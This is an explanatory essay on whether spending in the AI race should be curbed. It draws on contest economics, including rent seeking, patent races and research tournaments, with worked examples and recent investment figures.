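# Should AI race spending be curbed if racing also produces innovation?

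## The question, and contest spending as waste, 1967–1980

In economics, a contest is a competition in which every participant pays for its effort, whether or not it wins. Lobbying campaigns, lawsuits and patent races are contests, and so is the rivalry among the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Economists have two accounts of what this spending is worth. The theory of rent seeking, which grew out of work on tariffs and monopolies in the 1960s and 1970s, treats it as waste, so a tax or ceiling on it leaves society better off. Under the later theory of research tournaments, the spending produces something useful, and limiting it in these ways can do harm. Whether governments should curb spending in the AI race depends largely on which account fits the race.

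Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together forecast capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, much of it for data centres and their chips, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the same companies' plans in January at a little over $640 billion, so the total grew by roughly $80 billion to $100 billion within the year. Stijn van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School also counts Oracle and puts spending at $416 billion for 2025, with a forecast of $801 billion for 2026, which is 113 per cent of the five companies' cash from operations. He expects US spending on the build-out to average 3.6 per cent of gross domestic product from 2025 to 2032, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026), compared with 2.2 per cent for railways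 between 1870 and 1890.

Some economists think the structure of the competition leads AI companies to spend too much. Bill Dudley, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, counts at least seven or eight companies that want to supply AI computing on the largest scale and expects perhaps two or three of them to dominate the industry, according to 金融界's *前纽约联储主席杜德利警告，AI基建投入或破10万亿美元，可能引发大范围产能过剩* (2026). In his op-ed, published in India as Mint's *AI boom*, he calls the race "mostly a winner-take-all type of contest" and predicts overinvestment for that reason. He writes that the build-out will cost more than $10 trillion if the companies carry out all their current plans, and that they would need $3 trillion or more in annual revenue to earn an adequate return because the equipment loses value so fast.

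The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, models a similar argument in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. Its economists suggest that companies are racing partly because they believe only a few of them will end up with the market. In the model, the sector's total surplus shrinks as competition pushes investment up, and it can turn negative if AI disappoints. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper whose views are its authors' own, fits a contest model to company accounts and disclosed deals. It estimates that the companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, which makes about a third of their spending excess. If demand is less elastic, meaning that cheaper AI would attract fewer extra sales, the estimate rises to about three times, and the excess to about two-thirds.

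These claims are not all about the same thing. Dudley uses the $3 trillion figure to test whether investors will get their money back, but investors can lose money on things that turn out to be very useful to everyone else. The surplus in the BIS report is the industry's own balance, calculated as revenue minus investment and debt service. It leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, what other people learn from the research, and any harm to bystanders. Judging whether a race wastes resources requires counting those items too.

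### What counts as waste

A contestant's *effort* is the resources it commits to winning, which in AI means mostly research and computing. The *prize* is what the winner gains privately, such as profit or market leadership. An *outside benefit* is value that a contestant's spending creates for people who are not in the contest, for instance a published method that a hospital can use, and an outside harm is a cost that falls on such people. A *transfer* is a payment that moves money between people without using up resources. With these terms the welfare account is short:

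social surplus = prize + outside benefits − outside harms − resources used

Transfers do not count in the social total, because one person's payment is another person's receipt. Headline spending figures therefore overstate the resources used to the extent that chip prices include profit for the chipmaker. Similarly, if the winner's profit comes from its customers, say through a monopoly price, the same amount must also be counted as an outside harm, and the two cancel. Nor is all capital spending effort as defined here. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), and a data centre that serves paying customers would be worth building even without a race.

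A government that wants to reduce effort can impose a *cap*, an upper limit on each contestant's effort (contestants can also agree on one themselves). It can *tax* effort, so that each unit costs more than the resources in it. Or it can charge an *entry fee*, a fixed sum for taking part, regardless of how much the contestant then spends.

### Tullock, Krueger and Posner

The argument that contest spending is waste began with Tullock (1967), *The Welfare Costs of Monopolies, Tariffs, and Theft*. It opens by remarking that economists who measured the cost of monopolies and tariffs kept finding very little, although economists normally deplore both. Arnold Harberger had estimated the loss from monopoly in the US economy of the 1950s at about 0.1 per cent of gross national product, according to Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*.

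The figure is small because the older measure left out the money that moves from customers to the monopolist. Suppose a monopolist raises the price of a good from 10 to 12 and sales fall from 100 units to 90. The remaining customers pay 180 more than before, which the older measure excluded as a transfer. It counted as a cost to society only the loss on the ten sales that no longer take place, which is about 10 if demand falls in a straight line.

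But people use up resources to obtain transfers and to prevent them. Theft, the third item in Tullock's title, is the plainest case. Stealing a bicycle only transfers it, but the thief uses up time, and the locks that other cyclists buy use up steel. Similarly, a firm that stands to gain 180 from a protected market has reason to spend up to 180 on lawyers and lobbyists to get the protection. If rivals for that protection spend 180 in total, the monopoly costs society 190.

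Anne Krueger named the activity rent seeking in 1974. (A rent here is income above what it takes to draw a resource into its present use.) She studied import quotas, which make a licence to bring in scarce goods worth money, so traders compete for it. Richard Posner applied the reasoning to monopoly and regulation in 1975. *Rent dissipation* is the share of the prize's value that contestants use up in competing for it, and both Krueger and Posner argued that with free entry this share is 100 per cent. As long as contestants together spend less than the prize is worth, taking part is profitable on average, so more join until the profit is gone.

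Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, explain why economists found the assumption of complete dissipation attractive. Figures on lobbyists' spending are hard to find, but if dissipation is complete, economists can measure the social cost by the value of the privilege, which is often easier to observe.

The weak point of the full-dissipation claim is its assumption of free entry. Hillman and Samet cite Franklin Fisher's 1985 criticism that connections, inside knowledge or having got there first can restrict a contest to a handful of participants. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) reports that Tullock objected in 1980 that the claim could "explain too much". He gave examples in which total spending seemed to fall well short of the prize, and a model in which it does.

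### The lottery contest

In Tullock's model spending works like buying raffle tickets. Each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. Write V for the prize, x for what one contestant spends and X for what all of them spend together. That contestant can expect to gain

V · x/X − x

Another unit of spending buys a larger share of the tickets, though it adds less the more tickets the contestant already holds. The contestant therefore stops at the point where one more unit of spending would add exactly one unit of expected prize:

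V · (X − x)/X² = 1

If all n contestants are equal, each spends the same amount and X = nx. Putting that into the condition gives

x = (n − 1)V/n²

and total spending of (n − 1)V/n. Take a prize worth 100. Two contestants spend 25 each, so they use up 50 between them. Five contestants spend 16 each and use up 80. Each one spends less as the field grows, because its chances are worse, but the total keeps climbing towards the full prize. With the seven or eight companies that Dudley counts in AI the total would be about 86 or 88, if they were equal, which they are not.

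Two contestants who know all this would both gain if they agreed to spend less and kept to it, but each would be tempted to spend more. Suppose both spend 10. Each has an even chance of winning and an expected net gain of 40, compared with 25 in equilibrium. If one of them doubles its spending to 20, it wins two times in three and its expected gain rises to 46.7, while its rival's falls to 23.3. The first gains 6.7 and the second loses 16.7, so together they lose 10, which is the extra money spent. Both face this temptation, and it disappears only when both spend 25.

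As Cornes and Hartley point out, the formula does not depend on there being a single winner. If the contestants split the prize in proportion to their spending, x/X is a market share instead of a probability and the arithmetic is unchanged. So the waste argument does not require AI to be a strictly winner-take-all market. This matters because Dudley expects two or three survivors.

The share of the prize that contestants use up does depend on the returns to spending and on how equal the contestants are. Cornes and Hartley analyse diminishing returns, where doubling one's spending less than doubles one's weight in the draw. If weight grows with the square root of spending, dissipation is half as large: 25 for two contestants and 40 for five. Inequality also lowers it. If one contestant's dollar counts for as much as four of its rival's, the favourite wins four times in five, and together they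 spend only 32. As the gap widens, the total approaches zero. Inequality has less effect in a large field, because once there are enough strong contestants, the weak ones drop out and those who remain are nearly equal.

Entry costs work in the other direction. Suppose that joining the contest uses up resources worth 4. With five contestants, each can expect to gain 4 from the contest itself, which just covers the cost of joining, so no more than five will enter. They spend 80 on competing and 20 on joining, which uses up the whole prize. Cornes and Hartley find that, in general, contestants use up nearly all of the prize when entry costs are small and anyone may pay them, even where diminishing returns would otherwise limit their spending. Krueger's and Posner's conclusion thus survives Tullock's objection better than the two-contestant example suggests, provided entry is open. At the AI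 frontier, where entry costs are enormous, a small number of contestants is not by itself evidence that little is wasted, because the entry costs must be counted too.

In the lottery, luck also helps decide the winner. In an all-pay auction the largest outlay always wins, so a rival can overturn a narrow lead by spending slightly more. Contestants therefore compete until none of them can expect a profit, and on average they together spend as much as the prize is worth. Hillman and Samet proved that this holds even with only two contestants. The result fails if the contest requires a minimum stake or if the contestants dislike risk. An AI race would look like the auction if the biggest computing budget reliably produced the best model, and more like the lottery if a clever idea could beat a bigger budget.

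### What a tax or a cap saves

If the government taxes effort at 100 per cent in the earlier example of two equal contestants and a prize of 100, each unit of effort costs a contestant 2, with 1 paying for resources and 1 going to the treasury. Each contestant then buys half as much effort, 12.5 instead of 25. Total spending on resources falls from 50 to 25, and the tax raises 25. A cap of 12.5 on each contestant has the same effect on resources, because both would like to spend more and so spend exactly the limit.

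| | Effort of each | Resources used | Tax revenue | Left to the contestants | Social surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 25 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Tax of 100 per cent | 12.5 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Cap of 12.5 each | 12.5 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 75 |

Surplus rises from 50 to 75 under either policy, and the two differ only in who gets the 25 saved. It goes to the public under the tax and stays with the contestants under the cap. The tax leaves the contestants no worse off than before, since they pay out the same total and have the same chances of winning. Companies in a wasteful contest should therefore prefer a cap to either a tax or no policy.

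The cap has to bind both contestants. If one limits itself to 12.5 while the other stays free, the free one does best by spending about 22.9, and it then wins nearly two times in three. The contestant that held back can expect 22.9 instead of the 25 it had before, while its rival can expect about 41.8. Total spending falls from 50 to about 35, so society gains on this account, but the gain goes to the rival, and the contestant that held back is worse off. A common rule, one limit that binds every contestant, removes that disadvantage.

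An entry fee raises surplus by reducing the number of contestants. With free entry, five contestants spend a total of 80. If each must pay the treasury a fee of 12, only two enter, because a third could expect to gain only about 11 from the contest. Those two spend 50, so surplus rises from 20 to 50. The 24 that the treasury collects is a transfer, so it is not subtracted from surplus, whereas the entry cost in the earlier example was subtracted because it used up real resources. Having fewer contestants does no harm here only because additional contestants produce nothing of value in the model.

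All of this assumes equal rivals. Between unequal ones, a cap can backfire. In an all-pay auction, it can stop the favourite from far outspending a weaker rival, who may then spend heavily instead of spending little. The added waste could be large because, judging by Cornes and Hartley's numbers for unequal contestants, a lopsided contest may use up only a small part of the prize without a cap.

### The assumption behind the verdict

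The tax and the cap look good in the table because of the assumption that effort changes who wins but creates nothing. In the welfare account, outside benefits and harms are both zero and the prize is 100 whatever anyone spends, so policy can change only the resources used. Cornes and Hartley state the condition explicitly, writing that the value of the prize measures the waste if the spending "has no economic value".

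Tightening the cap shows how much the result depends on the assumption. A limit of 12.5 gives a surplus of 75, a limit of 5 gives 90, and a limit of almost nothing gives almost 100, with the winner chosen more or less at random. This is good advice for import licences, because the licence already exists, somebody will get it, and a draw costs less than a lobbying war. Applied to AI, it would put the ideal investment close to zero, which would leave no models to sell and no market to lead, because the effort in an AI race partly creates the prize.

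*The AI investment race* avoids this trap. It puts the efficient level of investment well above zero and finds that companies exceed it by around half in what the paper calls a conservative baseline. But such a result depends on an estimate of what the investment is worth, which the contest alone cannot provide. Rivalry explains why companies spend more than is good for them as a group. Whether they also spend more than is good for everyone else depends on the two terms that the rent-seeking model sets to zero. The cap in the table destroys value if each extra dollar of effort benefits outsiders by more than a dollar, and it is worth more than the table shows if that effort exposes them to serious harm.

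## Patent races and excess research, 1968–1987

The verdict on rent-seeking may not apply to research, because research can produce something useful. Economists traditionally worried about too little research, since inventors cannot collect all that their discoveries are worth to others. But from the late 1960s, several economists showed that competition to be first can lead companies to spend too much on research, even when it succeeds and people want the result.

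### Innovating too early

Barzel (1968), in *Optimal timing of innovations*, studied when companies innovate. Suppose that a new product costs 100 to develop, no matter when a company develops it. Its market would bring in 2 a year now, growing by 3 per cent a year. The discount rate, at which future money loses value compared with money today, is 5 per cent. Developing the product now would earn income worth 100, so the company would just break even. Waiting a year would save 5 in interest on the development cost and lose only 2 in income. The company does best to wait until the market would bring in 5 a year, which takes about 30 years. The right to develop the product at that date is worth about 33 in today's money.

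A company with an exclusive right would wait. If the right goes to whoever develops the product first, waiting is too risky, because a rival can move slightly earlier and still make a profit. Development moves earlier until no profit is left, which in this example means today. Only one company spends the 100, so no work is duplicated, and customers want the product. Competition has still used up the entire 33, so rent dissipation is complete.

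This conclusion assumes that the company's income measures the whole benefit. If users initially gain 3 a year beyond what they pay, delaying by a year saves 5 but also loses society 5 in benefits, so today is the right date after all.

### The private value of being first

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, asked what it is worth to know something before other people do. In his main example, everyone owns claims to next year's corn that yield 200 units in one state of the world and 80 in another. A person who alone learns that the better state is coming can sell their claims on the worse state, buy more claims on the better one and end up with about 333 units. This gain comes from the people on the other side of the trades. If everybody learns the news at once, prices adjust immediately and everybody still ends up with 200 units. The community should therefore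 pay nothing for the forecast, although each member would pay a good deal to be the only one to have it.

Public forecasts become useful once people can change what they produce in response, but Hirshleifer found that the private reward for knowing first remains excessive. He extended the argument to inventions. Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin in 1794 and largely failed to enforce the patent. But he knew first how the machine could affect the price of cotton and of land suited to growing it, and could have speculated on both. Such profits have no fixed relation to the usefulness of the invention. Hirshleifer concluded that these profits weaken the case for patents, but he could not show that inventors need no patent protection at all.

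Disagreement about who will win makes the problem worse. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to stage and gives society knowledge worth $5. An owner who is sure of having the fastest horse expects to win $90 in bets, so he would not pay for the race by himself. Several such owners will share the cost, although at most one of them is right. The same could happen in AI if every company expects to be among the few survivors that Dudley predicts.

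A company deciding whether to race ignores two effects on others. One is what its rivals lose if it wins in their place, and ignoring this leads it to do too much research. Economists call a gain at rivals' expense *business stealing*, because it only moves the prize from one contestant to another. The other effect is what users and other outsiders gain beyond what they pay, which the company ignores and so does too little research. Whether a race produces too much research depends on which effect is larger.

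### Races with an uncertain finish

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, included the rivals' losses in a model of a race whose discovery date is uncertain. Each company pays for its research at the start. This spending buys it a *discovery rate*, the chance per unit of time that its research succeeds, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. A company's chance of eventually winning equals its share of the companies' combined discovery rate, much like a share of the tickets in Tullock's lottery. Unlike in the lottery, effort does some good, because a higher combined rate brings the discovery forward.

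Loury found that as more companies join a race, each spends less, but the discovery still arrives sooner. If the discovery is worth the same to society as to the winner, the race wastes resources because too many companies compete and each spends too much for the number competing. Each overspends because it ignores the harm to its rivals' chances of winning.

In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde published a reformulation, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published a related model. Pankaj Tandon named the problem in the title of his 1983 paper, *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, describe the models of Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz as memoryless, meaning that past spending does not affect the current chance of success. In these models, no company can pull visibly ahead, so all keep competing hard.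 This assumption suits the search for a single idea better than AI, where companies accumulate equipment and know-how and a leader may discourage the rest.

### Nine labs where two would be best

A simplified version of Loury's race shows how large the excess can be. Suppose that a lab must pay F = 10 up front to take part and then has a discovery rate of λ = 0.1 a year, so that it would need ten years on average if it worked alone. The discount rate is r = 0.05 a year, and the winner's prize is V = 100. With n labs the combined discovery rate is nλ, and a prize that arrives when the first of them succeeds is worth

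V · nλ/(r + nλ)

in today's money. All the labs are equally likely to collect it, so each can expect a net gain of

λV/(r + nλ) − F

The table shows the effects of adding labs to the race. Its last three columns give the social surplus for different values of the discovery to society.

| Labs | Average wait | Net gain each lab expects | Surplus if social value is 100 | Surplus if it is 500 | Surplus if it is 2,500 |
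|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 56.7 | 56.7 | 323.3 | 1,656.7 |
| 2 | 5 years | 30.0 | 60.0 | 380.0 | 1,980.0 |
| 5 | 2 years | 8.2 | 40.9 | 404.5 | 2,222.7 |
| 9 | 1.1 years | 0.5 | 4.7 | 383.7 | 2,278.4 |
| 10 | 1 year | −0.5 | −4.8 | 376.2 | 2,281.0 |

Nine labs enter, because the ninth can still expect a small gain but a tenth would expect a loss. If the discovery is worth 100 to society as well as to the winner, two labs would be best, producing a surplus of 60. Nine labs would together spend 90 on a discovery with a present value of 94.7, leaving a surplus of 4.7.

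The second lab shortens the average wait for the discovery by five years, but the ninth shortens it by about seven weeks, which raises the discovery's present value by only 0.6. The ninth lab still expects to win 10.5 before costs, and the other 9.9 comes from the expected winnings of the other eight labs. Entering makes sense for the ninth lab, even though it wastes more than nine-tenths of the money it spends.

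An entry fee would correct this. With a fee of 20, two labs would still enter, but a third would stay out because it could expect only 18.6 from the race. Surplus would rise from 4.7 to 60, of which 40 would go to the treasury.

### When the verdict reverses

The picture changes if the discovery also benefits outsiders. Let S be its value to society, meaning the prize plus outside benefits minus outside harms. When n labs are already racing, one more raises the present value of the discovery to society by roughly

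S · rλ/(r + nλ)²

and uses up resources worth F. Labs keep entering until F is about equal to what one of them can expect to win, λV/(r + nλ). Entry is therefore too low at the margin if the extra lab would contribute more than that:

S · rλ/(r + nλ)² > λV/(r + nλ)

Dividing both sides by λV/(r + nλ) and rearranging gives

S/V > (r + nλ)/r

The right-hand side is 19 with nine labs and 20 at the exact break-even point, which lies between nine and ten labs. Counting only whole labs gives almost the same answer, since the tenth lab adds more than its cost of 10 only if the discovery is worth about 2,000 to society, or 20 times the prize.

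The threshold is so high because a discovery that nine labs are seeking will probably come soon anyway, and at a discount rate of 5 per cent it loses little value in the meantime. The threshold is lower when early benefits matter more. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, nine labs would just break even, and the ratio of social to private value would need to exceed 10. Later economists have tried to measure this ratio for research in general. The ratio can be less than one if the discovery does harm. A catastrophe hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster caused by AI development, could also make speed harmful.

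But the condition only determines whether one more lab would be worth having. A severe cap on the number of labs can do harm at much lower ratios. Cutting the number from nine to two saves 70 but lengthens the average wait by almost four years. That is worthwhile only if the discovery's value to society is below 475, which is less than five times the prize. At a social value of 500, the best number of labs is five, but keeping all nine is still slightly better than cutting to two. A government that knew only that there were too many labs therefore could not tell whether a particular cap would help.

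The arithmetic also treats the nine labs as independent attempts. If all nine pursue the same approach and it cannot work, the extra eight contribute nothing. IPdigit, a blog on competition and innovation, cites Suzanne Scotchmer's point that a race makes success more likely when inventors have different ideas about how to solve the problem. A lab that tries something nobody else would have tried is worth more to society than the ninth lab in the example.

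### What the loser gets

Companies in Loury's model pay for research once, at the start, while those in Lee and Wilde's keep paying until one of them wins. This difference changes how companies respond to each other. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, used a model of the second type and found that in a winner-take-all race, a company that tries harder leads its rival to try harder too. In Loury's model, by contrast, companies cut back when they face more competition.

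Doraszelski's main result is that the excess depends on the winner taking all. In his first example, two companies compete for a patent worth 0.23 and the loser gets nothing. Each makes almost twice the effort that would maximise their joint gain, and about 12 per cent of that gain is lost. In the second example, the loser can copy the winner immediately and at no cost, so both receive 0.23. Each company makes only 56 per cent of the effort that would be best for both, since it can wait for the other to do the work, and the loss is about 5 per cent. Between these extremes, the companies try too hard if staying in the race is worth more to each than losing it, and not hard enough if it is worth less.

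Whether competition makes AI labs spend too much therefore depends partly on how much a lab can earn by matching a rival's model a few months late. The easier a leading model is to copy, the weaker the case that it does, even before counting any benefit to users.

Both examples ignore effects on outsiders. Doraszelski notes that users' gains and knowledge that helps other companies would raise the social value above the private value. He also notes that the social value might fall below the private value because companies build "patent fences" around an innovation to block substitutes and improvements. Such research earns money for its owner by holding others back.

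His remedy is to change the rewards. In the winner-take-all example, the companies choose the best level of effort if the authorities cut the winner's reward from 0.23 to about 0.11 and still give the loser nothing, or if they give the winner 0.158 and the loser 0.073. Each company is worse off than in the unregulated race under the first scheme and slightly better off under the second. A regulator who can influence the reward for second place may therefore not need to limit effort directly, but setting the rewards correctly requires knowing the social value of the discovery.

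Rasmusen (1987), in *Excessive Productive Search*, argued that search can be excessive even when nobody is racing. In his model, workers look for good jobs, which appear at a steady rate. Whoever takes one leaves fewer for the others, who must then search longer. A tax on searching or on taking a good job corrects this. He suggested that the jobs could also stand for minerals or innovations. The argument deserves less weight than the published models because Rasmusen abandoned the draft, which he said a good referee had persuaded him to do. It also assumes that searching does not affect how many new things there are to find, which is often wrong in research because one discovery can suggest several others.

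### Evidence from structural biology

Few empirical studies have tested these models. Testing them is difficult partly because, according to IPdigit, companies file patents for many reasons other than beating a rival, so it is hard to tell which companies are racing. Hill and Stein found a field of science in which races are visible. They examined whether people in a hurry do worse work, a possible drawback of racing that the models above leave out.

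In their model, two scientists may be working on the same problem, and neither knows how far the other has got. Spending longer on the project improves the result but increases the risk that the other will publish first. The most promising problems attract the most competition, so scientists rush their work on them.

Hill and Stein tested this in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive includes objective measures of each structure's quality, such as how detailed the experimental data are and how well the proposed shape fits them. It also records the dates of data collection and deposit. Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein. They estimated each structure's potential by predicting its citations from things scientists knew beforehand, including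 the protein's type, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it.

They then used the 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company labs to compare proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. About 6 per cent of the low-potential projects ended in a race between teams, and the share was nearly 4 percentage points higher for high-potential projects. Scientists finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months (11 per cent) sooner, but the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

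Difficulty seems to explain only a small part of the quality gap between promising proteins and others. When Hill and Stein controlled for the size of the protein, a strong predictor of difficulty, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. It also persisted among projects led by the same scientist, although the difference in speed was then no longer statistically significant.

A further check used 4,219 structures from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and have less reason to care about being first. The quality of their structures did not fall as steeply with potential as it did for other teams, which is evidence against difficulty as the explanation. They also took slightly longer over the more promising proteins. In a survey experiment covering several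 sciences, researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

The evidence on quality is stronger than the evidence on speed. Hill and Stein could measure time only from when the X-ray data were collected, which leaves out the often slow process of growing protein crystals, so they interpret the speed results more cautiously.

Later teams usually made up most of the lost quality, but they had to repeat the work, because improving a structure nearly always requires a new experiment. At $120,000 per repeat, Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that racing had left at low quality. With a wider range of assumptions about the cost of an experiment, the estimate runs from $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. These figures do not show that science would be better off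 without competition, because they count only the cost of the repeated work. Hill and Stein acknowledge that competition can also make scientists work harder and disclose their results sooner.

A scientist who wants credit for a discovery has to publish it, and most journals in this field also require authors to deposit the structure. Rivals and outsiders can then use the work and correct it. A company competing for a commercial prize can sell a product while keeping its methods secret, so others learn less from its work and fewer people can find its mistakes. But its customers can leave if the product is poor, so it has a reason to avoid defects they can notice.

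The harm from haste also depends on what happens before someone corrects the work. A poor protein structure can mislead other researchers until a better one replaces it, and the cost of replacing it is known. Estimating the harm from that cost would give too low a figure for a technology whose defects cause serious damage before anyone can correct them.

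## Research tournaments and useful effort, 1995–2003

In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway offered £500 for the best steam locomotive, and George and Robert Stephenson won with the Rocket. Fullerton, Linster and colleagues cite this in *Acquisition Reform* (1999) as an early research tournament, a contest in which a sponsor promises a prize for the best innovation. In the rent-seeking models, the aim is to award a prize with as little spending as possible. A tournament sponsor, by contrast, wants the innovation, so it is paying for the contestants' effort. Even so, the economists who worked out the theory between 1995 and 2003 concluded that sponsors should not let everybody compete.

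### Too many useful draws

*Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) explains why a buyer of research might offer a prize instead of an ordinary contract. The buyer often cannot observe how much work a company puts in, and a court cannot verify how good the result is, so an ordinary contract would be hard to enforce. But a court can check whether the buyer has paid a fixed prize to one of the contestants.

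In Taylor's model, research works like drawing numbers at random. In each of a fixed number of periods, a company can pay for one more draw, and at the end it submits its best. It cannot see what its rivals have drawn. Its best strategy is to keep drawing until it has an idea above a certain quality.

A simpler version, in which each contestant makes only one draw, shows how such research can be excessive. Suppose that an idea's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best idea is worth 100 times its quality to the sponsor and nothing to anybody else. A draw costs 1 and the prize is 50. The best of n draws has an expected quality of n/(n + 1), so the social surplus is

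100n/(n + 1) − n

Each draw costs 1. The ninth draw raises the expected value of the best idea by 1.1 and the tenth by only 0.9, so nine draws are best. With free entry, however, fifty contestants enter, because they keep joining as long as an equal chance of winning 50 is worth at least the cost of a draw.

| Draws | Expected value of best idea | Cost of draws | Social surplus | Sponsor's surplus | Contestants' gain |
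|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 1 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 2 | 64.7 | 16.7 | 48.0 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 9 | 81.0 | 40.0 | 41.0 |
| 50 | 98.0 | 50 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 0.0 |

Each of the 50 draws is research that might produce the best idea. But the last 41 draws cost 41 in total and raise the value of the best idea by only 8, so a limit of nine draws would increase social surplus by 33. A limit of two would achieve about half of that increase, and a limit of one almost none.

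The sponsor's surplus is the value of the best idea minus the prize. For society the prize is a transfer, so social surplus is the value of the best idea minus the cost of the draws. If the prize is fixed at 50, the sponsor does best with free entry, which is the worst of the four outcomes for society, because the contestants pay for the extra draws. The sponsor would prefer nine draws only if it could recover the contestants' gain. It could charge each of nine contestants an entry fee of a little over 4.5, which would raise its surplus from 40 to about 81. Or it could cut the prize to 9, which would attract exactly nine contestants without a limit on entry.

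Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026) point out in *Search Contests* that Taylor's sponsor uses entry fees to take all of the contestants' surplus. The sponsor's interest therefore matches society's, as long as the innovation does not affect anyone else.

Taylor's own argument against free entry was that each company searches less when it has more rivals. Ozdenoren and Erkurt found a mistake in his derivation. Another rival reduces each company's chance of winning, which discourages search, but also makes stopping at a mediocre idea riskier. When draws are cheap, the second effect can be larger. Suppose each company may draw twice, again at a cost of 1 and for a prize of 50. By Ozdenoren and Erkurt's formula, each of two companies will stop after one draw if it is in the top 15 per cent. With ten companies, the first draw has to be in the top 7 per cent, but with 40, the top 75 per cent is enough.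 Taylor's claim is therefore wrong for small fields with cheap draws but right for crowded fields, which free entry tends to produce. List, van Soest and colleagues similarly find, in *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, that effort rises with the number of contestants if good draws are likely and falls if they are not.

Even a well-designed tournament is an imperfect way to search. In the example, a single researcher who could see each draw before paying for the next would stop at the first idea worth more than about 86. This would take seven draws on average and leave an average surplus of about 86. Nine simultaneous draws leave a smaller surplus because a good early result can't save the cost of the remaining draws. Contestants who cannot see each other's results may keep searching after one of them has found something good enough, or they may all run out of time. Taylor concluded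 that the best tournament balances the risk of overshooting the ideal quality against the risk of falling short.

Fullerton and colleagues tested his model on 103 people at the University of New Mexico, who paid to draw random numbers between 0 and 999. The highest number in each group won a prize. Most people followed a stopping rule, although some stopped too early and others too late. Average effort and the winning numbers were close to the predictions. The exceptions were mainly longer tournaments with several competitors, where there was time for the extra draws of people who searched too much to outweigh the missing draws of those who searched too little, so total research was sometimes excessive. Fullerton and colleagues advised the US government, which buys weapons through such competitions, to watch the number of competitors and the length of the tournament instead of each company's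 effort. They acknowledged that the experiment was simple. The participants knew the odds and the cost of every draw, which a company doing research usually does not.

### Why two contestants can be enough

In *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, Fullerton and McAfee (1996) model companies with different research costs. Each company decides how many draws to make, and its chance of winning is its share of all the draws, as in the lottery contest. They found that the sponsor can obtain a given amount of research most cheaply with two contestants. This result holds only if the ratio of the least efficient entrant's cost to the average entrant's cost does not fall as more companies enter.

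Suppose a sponsor wants 40 research draws. Each draw costs 1, and each company that takes part also has a fixed cost of 5. If two equally efficient companies compete for a prize of 80, each makes 20 draws and expects to earn 15 after costs. The sponsor can recover this through entry fees, so its total cost is 50. With five companies, a prize of 50 would produce the same 40 draws, but each company would expect to lose 3. The sponsor would have to cover those losses, bringing its total cost to 65. The smaller field therefore saves the sponsor 15, the fixed cost of three unnecessary companies, without reducing the amount of research.

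When companies differ in efficiency, the sponsor also wants the two most efficient ones. It may not know which they are, and an ordinary auction for places in the tournament can select the wrong ones. A company has to consider what a place would be worth if it only just got in, which would mean its rivals were more efficient. For a very efficient company, those rivals would be formidable, so it may bid no more than a weaker company would. Fullerton and McAfee proposed an alternative, described by Fullerton and colleagues, in which every applicant pays its bid whether or not it gets a place.

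Fullerton and McAfee also considered contestants who start with ideas of their own. If everybody knows that one of them already has a good enough idea, nobody does more research, and the sponsor gets nothing better for its prize. With draws costing 1 and a prize of 50, an idea in roughly the top 2 per cent is good enough, because a rival's next draw would beat it only about one time in 50.

In *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, Che and Gale (2003) studied a sponsor that cannot charge for entry and suppliers that cannot profit by selling the innovation elsewhere. Their model leaves out luck, so more effort always produces a better innovation. They found that in a large class of contests, the sponsor does best to invite two suppliers and let each name its own prize after innovating. The sponsor then picks the offer with the largest surplus, meaning the innovation's value minus the prize.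 A supplier with a better innovation can ask for a larger prize, so it has a reason to improve even an innovation that would have won anyway. Adding a third supplier would make the other two less likely to recover their costs and so less willing to invest, while the sponsor would still use only one innovation.

If one of the two suppliers is more efficient, Che and Gale recommend handicapping it. As in the lottery contest, unequal rivals make less effort, so a closer contest draws more effort from both. That extra effort would be wasted in a rent-seeking contest, but the sponsor of a research contest wants it.

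Two is again the best number of companies in Ozdenoren and Erkurt's version of Taylor's model, which has no limit on the number of draws, but for a different reason. If each draw costs 1 and the prize is 50, two companies each hold out for an idea in the top 4 per cent and make 25 draws on average. Five companies each settle for the top 10 per cent and make ten draws on average. Total spending is 50 in both cases, equal to the prize. The best idea is worth about 98.7 on average with two companies and 98.3 with five. Reducing the field slightly improves the result but saves nothing, because the remaining companies search longer. To reduce spending, the sponsor would have to offer a smaller prize.

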